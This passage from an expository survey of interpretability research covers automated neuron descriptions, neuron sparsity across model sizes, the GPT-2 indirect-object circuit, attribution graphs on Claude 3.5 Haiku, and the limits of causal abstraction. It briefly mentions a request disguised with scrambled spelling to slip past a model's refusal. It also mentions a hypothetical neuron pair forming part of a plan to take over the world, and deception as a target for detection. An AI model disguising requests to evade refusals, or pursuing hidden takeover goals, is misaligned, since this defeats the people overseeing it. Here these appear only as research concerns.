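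AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons by running experiments on them, and the team tested the descriptions. In one test, a judge model given only a neuron's description was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, for example, very little random text will be related to its topic, and passages about Wyoming would be harder to rule out. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, and only about one of those would make the neuron fire.

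*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a similar test on a smaller scale. GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then tried to sort 20 new passages into the ten that activated it and the ten that didn't. For a network trained to use few neurons at a time, the sorting was right 86.6% of the time. That was 43% better than for an ordinary network with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary network, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between that 61% and Goodfire's 95% could be because Goodfire studied a far larger model, or because its describer was an agent that can run experiments, which learns more than a small model that reads a list of examples.

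Simulation is a more demanding test. Removing a neuron damages the network's predictions. The team asked a model to guess the neuron's activation on each token from the description, replaced the real activations with those guesses, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If removing the neuron did 100 units of damage and only 80 could be undone, the simulation would have undone about 58.

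The team also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something general, because a summary of the known examples would give little guidance on how to write text that produces stronger activations.

None of these tests settles which texts the descriptions hold for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks what text the results rest on and suggests trying inputs such as gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron for Colorado might behave quite differently on gibberish. The post also proposes judging an explanation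 by whether it predicts the model's behavior any better than just reading the prompt does.

### What each neuron writes

A neuron responds to many texts, but it always writes along the same direction in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to revisit three objections that had turned the field against neurons. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, which had called neurons unnatural units three years earlier.

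One objection to reading individual neurons is that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output.

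Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron whose output direction mixed "John" with something unrelated would add both every time it fired, and such neurons seem to be rare. The result doesn't rule out a neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The John neuron doesn't have that problem, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

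Another objection is that layers might represent the same concept differently, which would make a description from one layer useless in the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes descriptions more useful, since a person doesn't have to learn a new code for each layer.

The last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is partly right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone can still read how the model recalls it, but the explanation is longer than "this neuron stores the fact".

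If a layer's neurons are often readable, a learned dictionary might just be rediscovering them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder entries read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron, and are active when it is. The other entries change with the random seed and don't match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This suggests that the layer doesn't compute with them in the way the transcoder does. But they represent many interpretable concepts that the neurons' output directions don't, so reading only the neurons would miss those concepts.

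### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study allowed loss to rise by Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

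In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share in Gemma 3, Google's open model family, fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still went up about twentyfold. The other families show the same pattern:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
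|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of this rise may come from how the study set its limit. A larger model starts with a lower loss, so an allowed increase of 2.9% is a smaller amount. A loss of 3.0 can rise by at most 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 by only 0.058. This difference is unlikely to account for a factor of 20.

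The title overstates how far the results contradict Cammarata. He expects larger models to have narrower neurons, with many neurons for particular kinds of car replacing one general car neuron, and a model with narrower neurons may well need more of them for each token. Each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear function. But with so many involved, no short account made of separate neurons can cover everything a large model does on a token. Explaining a single behavior may take far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found. The next planned step is a labeling study that would test the 90% figure directly.

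The study also qualifies the result for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model could stay within the limit while keeping 12%.

An expert's neurons look very selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of this selectivity comes from sorting the tokens first. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

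### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who worked out the modular addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata had conceded part of this in a footnote to the essay, where he explains that the 90% depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what one counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He cares less about the exact count than about why things share a neuron. If "diy" and "do it yourself" share one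 because they are related, it makes little difference to him whether that is one meaning or two.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that the mixtures are not arbitrary. That claim needs evidence, because people are good at finding connections after the fact. With a little effort, someone could connect the Titanic with Colorado. Researchers could test the claim by building fake neurons, each combining half the top passages of one neuron with half those of another, and measuring how often the same tools find one main job in the result. The 90% would be impressive if the tools did so for 5% of the fakes, but would mean much less if they did so for 60%.

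This worry is weaker for the V-shape description, because it predicted new images, and for Goodfire's descriptions when they are used to write new text. It applies in full to a label that someone attached to a list of examples and never tested on anything else.

Nanda's other concern would remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. He says it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. In his example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Reading the two neurons separately would not reveal this. The 286,000 neurons in use on one token form about 41 billion pairs, and even more groups of three.

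Cammarata is more hopeful, because he expects understanding some neurons to make others easier to understand. Each neuron takes its inputs from other neurons and sends its output to others, so a good description of one limits the possible descriptions of its neighbors, as in a crossword. He therefore suspects that explaining a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts people worry about most, such as those behind deception. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

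## Tracing how the parts work together

Even correct labels for every part would not explain how a network arrives at an answer. A model might have a feature for Texas and another for state capitals without combining them when it names Austin. Researchers find the connections either by changing one part and measuring how the others change, or by calculating from the weights and activations how much each part adds to the next.

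### Swapping activations between prompts

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a part's activation from the second run into the first, and let the rest of the network recompute. Ablation only removes a part's contribution, whereas patching replaces it with specific wrong information, so the change in the output suggests what the part carries.

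In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used patching to study how the 12-layer model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's preference as the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.55 over many such sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

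Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer to "John". The team ran the model on sentences altered this way, recorded the outputs of four attention heads, and inserted those outputs into runs on the original sentences. The logit difference fell to −3.16, meaning the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary" on the same prompt.

The four heads could be carrying the repeated name itself, or the position where it first appeared. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters both, so the team also built prompts that separate them:

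| Names in the prompt that supplies the activations | Repeated name | Where it first appeared | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (the original) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Unrelated names, second one repeated | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names, first one repeated | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
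| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

The heads carry both kinds of information, but position matters more. Reversing only the position lowers the difference by 4.54, and reversing only the name lowers it by 1.78. The two effects come close to simply adding up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·N

P is 1 when the position is original and −1 when it is reversed. N works the same way for the name, and is 0 when the name is unrelated. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

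### A circuit of 26 heads

These four heads belong to a larger circuit, which the team found by working backward from the output. They used a narrower version of the method, path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct route to one chosen destination and holds all other heads at their original values. This identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The result was 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

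| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at each token, which token came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect the same repetition directly |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
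| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Put simply, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, excludes it, and copies the other one. The evidence for the copying step is good. When the team calculated what a name mover would write if it attended to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

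The explanation also predicted that the model, if it relies on repetition, would make more mistakes when both names appear twice. With the sentence "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

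When the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But the averages came from sentences with the same grammar and different names, so the circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it predicts a name at all. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small solved only about 80% of such prompts. In the original study, it ranked the correct name above the other on 99.3% of prompts, probably a higher figure because ranking two names is easier than producing the right word.

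Removing all three name movers unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They could easily have missed other backups, so they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got equally worse. Both did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. However, a targeted search found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly the size of the whole effect.

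The MLP layers, which the team left running throughout, are another gap. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

The circuit is now mainly of historical interest, as a detailed account of one behavior in a very small model. It is also too well known to be a good test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 listing the main groups of heads and their numbers, but crediting the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did it. Later researchers automated the search for circuits. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that existing methods treated a circuit as the same at every token. That assumption suits this circuit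 poorly, because the duplicate token heads matter at the second "John" and the name movers matter at the end of the sentence.

### Attribution graphs

Patching needs a good pair of prompts, and choosing the pair takes some idea of what the model might be doing. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic presented in two companion papers in March 2025, need only one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

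The researchers begin by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

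Here a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer, but it hid a set of Copenhagen and Denmark features that had reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model also reinforces these features across layers, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works.

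The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so for each layer and token of a prompt the researchers add an error term equal to the difference between the original's output and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way.

They then freeze the attention patterns, meaning that each head keeps attending wherever it attended in the original run. They also freeze the rescaling steps. After this, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

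contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three inputs (the numbers here are invented). A Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.7. The total is 2.5, and the graph has one arrow for each contribution.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. For each feature, the researchers ignore the signs of the contributions and turn them into shares, which in the example are 51%, 31% and 18%. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If a Dallas feature supplies 60% of the Texas feature's input, the path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.51 ≈ 0.31. With the shares in a matrix A, the total influence along paths of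 every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. For example, the standard setting left 55 nodes for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

Finally, a person reads the features and groups those that have the same role on this prompt. Three features for the word "Digital" in different contexts become one group if all that matters here is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

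### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The attribution graph contains two paths to this answer. In the first, Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The second path is a memorized link that runs straight from Dallas to Austin.

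Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path on the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

In the best test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The model must have a step that leads from a state to its capital and that works even for a state the prompt never mentions. When the team inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to make those features much stronger to change the answer.

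Changes in the output are the most convincing evidence from such experiments, because the procedure holds activations in earlier layers fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

In a second, less predictable case, the team asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The team then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder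 may have lacked the right features.

### How much the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute without error terms to correct it, replacing every MLP layer in an 18-layer research model and letting attention work normally. With 10 million features, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text would presumably be higher.

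The graphs describe the corrected substitute, which needs a different test. The researchers made the same change to a feature in this substitute and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than single links.

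Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method themselves, and nobody else has checked the same prompts. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When a graph works, a trained person usually has the overall picture within an hour or two, although testing that picture takes longer.

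Other groups can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Circuits made of neurons

Much of the difficulty comes from the substitute, so researchers have also tried using the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they selected neurons by how strongly they were active, and a strongly active neuron may have little effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, later selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

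Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. The term m_circuit is its value when everything outside the circuit is set to its average, and m_none is its value when every unit is set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full logit difference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. In that test, a score near 0 means that the rest of the model contains no backup for the circuit.

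About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, about as good as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the outputs of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

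Choosing between a singular and a plural verb is a very simple behavior, though, and 200 neurons are a lot for a person to read. There are even more connections to read. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. Based on experiments with networks in which most weights are zero, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that judging circuits only by size and task performance can lead to misleading explanations.

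Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama trained for conversation. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match Anthropic's, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out the other 234 neurons.

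The interventions are more persuasive. Changing the strength of five of the six groups, all but the one for the concept of a state, altered the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

So two models, decomposed in different ways, show the same intermediate step. Neither study compared neurons selected by their effects with cross-layer transcoders on the same model, so it is unclear which gives the better graph. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

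### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the most serious omission. Both kinds of graph take as given where each head attends, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, a graph for Haiku shows only that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the step that matches the second "Aunt" with the first. A graph would fail in the same way on the indirect-object task, because most of that circuit controls where the name movers attend. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model picked out 1945.

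*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the token that is attending and one at the token it attends to, and adding the results to the graphs. The number of pairs can be large. If each token has 235 active features, two tokens have up to about 55,000 pairs. In 2026, Neuronpedia released a tool that also splits attention itself into features and lists the pairs that contribute most to which token each attention feature attends to. It works on Qwen3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the most widely used models. VPD's pieces of the attention weights offer another way to study this problem.

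Error terms cause trouble when the prompt is unusual. They have no inputs in the graph, so any path that reaches one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for safety work, where disguised requests are especially important.

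The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. If the model invents an answer about someone whose name is familiar but about whom it has learned little else, it does so because these features are off. The team found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, so the finding again required a good pair of prompts.

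Each graph also covers only one prompt. Feature splitting makes graphs harder to combine because it often prevents the same features from appearing across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Researchers could instead read the weights between features directly, since these are the same for every prompt. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Filtering the weights by how often two features are active together helps, but it also discards cases where one feature suppresses another.

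The approach worked best on addition, where the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They also found that their labels were unreliable. For example, a feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features can't be tested this completely. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to interpret graphs with less manual work, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B.

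A graph also explains only one output token. For the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like", which sets it up. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At one to two hours per graph, a person would need 2,000 to 4,000 hours to work through a 2,000-token answer, and would still have to join the graphs together.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) covers a whole answer by estimating how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on every token generated before it. Despite the name, its graphs connect pieces of text, not parts of the network. They could help researchers find the few steps in a long answer that are worth examining in detail inside the model. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can trace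 may widen as models grow.

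## Testing whether a decomposition is true and unique

Tools for finding features and circuits nearly always return something, so a result alone is weak evidence of how the network works. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false findings from neural networks. It argues that better statistics would remove only some of them, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well.

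A probe, a small model trained to read a property from activations, may find information that the network holds but never uses. Ablating a part may show that it matters without showing what it does. Researchers use causal abstraction to detect both problems.

### Swapping a value in a sum

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simple algorithm that might describe it. A researcher chooses a map from parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, changes one of those parts, and makes the matching change to its variable. The results should agree:

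map(network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

If this holds for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for the field, to guard against plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction attached. Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 it gives 6, and on 4, 7, 5 it gives 16. Copying S = 11 from the second run into the first should give 11 + 3 = 14. Here are two networks that each have one neuron, h, and a direct path for the remaining number:

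| | What the swapped part holds | Output for 1, 2, 3 | Output for 4, 7, 5 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | a + b | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Network P | a + b | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Network Q | b + c | 6 | 16 | 13 |

Both networks add correctly, but only P matches the algorithm after the swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which a network and an algorithm agree.

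Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. If h depends only on a + b, its activation on 1, 2, 3 should be interchangeable with its activation on 0, 3, 9, because 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 are equal. After this swap, P still outputs 6, while Q outputs 13. The test is weaker for vague hypotheses. If h may depend on all three numbers in any way, the only safe swap is with an identical input, so the hypothesis can't fail the test.

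A variable can also be spread over several neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so equality can be read only from the two together. In earlier work, researchers trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both differing. No set of its neurons lined up with the expected variables, but the researchers found the variables after rotating the activations. Maps therefore usually recombine activations first, and researchers train them by gradient descent to make the swaps agree.

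This flexibility lets a network pass the test for an intermediate sum it never computes. For the three-number sum, suppose network R has three neurons that copy a, b and c, and an output that adds all three in one step. R never computes a + b, but a map can recombine the neurons into h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃, and assign h₁ + h₂ to S. Swapping S in the example sets h₁ + h₂ to 11 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at −1, so the neurons become 5, 6 and 3, and the output is 14. The same method works for b + c and a + c, so R passes on every input for three different orders of addition.

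### When the map does the work

R's maps only add and subtract. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

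Roughly, if no two inputs share an activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can supply an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer, so all of the algorithm's steps are in the map.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with a single inner variable, the order of the names in the sentence. Their most powerful maps were reversible neural networks. With these maps, the swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time on Pythia language models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models couldn't do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, which has only two possible answers,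 agreement was over 80% for a small network with random weights.

With powerful maps, evidence about where a network computes something also disappeared. Agreement on the pair-comparison task fell substantially in the trained network's third layer when the maps were linear, meaning they only rotate the activations, but it was nearly perfect in every layer when they were nonlinear.

For an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, however, agreement stayed near 50% with every map, probably because even the largest map was too small. A map trained on sentences with one set of names also did badly when tested on sentences with another set. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

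Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if nearly any mapping counts, it is trivial to say that a physical system implements a computation. The standard answer was to require that the mapping also match causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument because it applies even to mappings that meet this requirement.

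### What justifies a simpler map

Allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do, makes the test more discriminating. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly even before training began, and at every stage afterward. A linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

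But restricting the test to linear maps needs a justification. Linear maps will miss any variables that networks store nonlinearly, as the onion-like features in small recurrent networks suggest some do, yet allowing any map makes the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps for the indirect-object task but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves. Researchers debated a similar question, how powerful a probe should be, for years without settling it.

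Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. Any map that satisfies the definition lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables, so the network does implement the algorithm in a weak sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. An explanation is usually good because it helps predict what the system will do in untested cases, and this predictive value could justify restricting the map.

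Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares each pair and then compares the two results, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. Similarly, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should still work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on such variants, including some where other prediction methods could fail.

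Accurate prediction on new inputs is a better reason than convenience to prefer linear maps, because new inputs could prove the predictions wrong. Whether a map is linear or traces circles, our trust in it should depend on whether its predictions hold up on new inputs. The nonlinear map that broke down on unfamiliar names clearly failed this test. But the test can't distinguish between the three orders of addition in Network R, because all three fit the network on every possible input.

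### Counting explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers use. They started from circuits and looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, and they also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the algorithms could fit.

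| What they counted | Condition for passing | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR perfectly with everything else deleted | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits | Each gate is consistent with its neuron's activations | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms | Network and algorithm agree on all swaps | 159 |

The average circuit had 535.8 readings. Even a single neuron can have more than one. Suppose a neuron adds the two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do.

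As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true counts of circuits and readings are higher, because the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

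Some of these competing explanations arise because the list of permitted descriptions is too limited. The neuron in the simple case computes a sum, which "OR" and "AND" both describe roughly. If "sum" were on the list, it would replace both. More of the competing explanations survive because the test is weak. A circuit that works when the rest of the network is deleted may fail when the rest takes other values, as adversarial ablation showed for a small language model.

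*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which deleting neurons can't identify a unique circuit, but a stronger test, forcing neurons to chosen values, can. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if either neuron is deleted, so A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce its output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But if a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both.

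Better interventions can eliminate explanations, but this example was easier because its designer knew where to intervene. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding the intervention that exposes them is an unsolved problem. Swaps were also not enough to single out one explanation of the XOR network, because all 159 placements passed them.

It isn't clear how these counts carry over to large models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network of fixed size had to compute several gates at once, though the drop leveled off after four gates. Language models perform a great many tasks in limited space, which might reduce the ambiguity. But they are also much larger than the networks in these experiments, where ambiguity increased with size.

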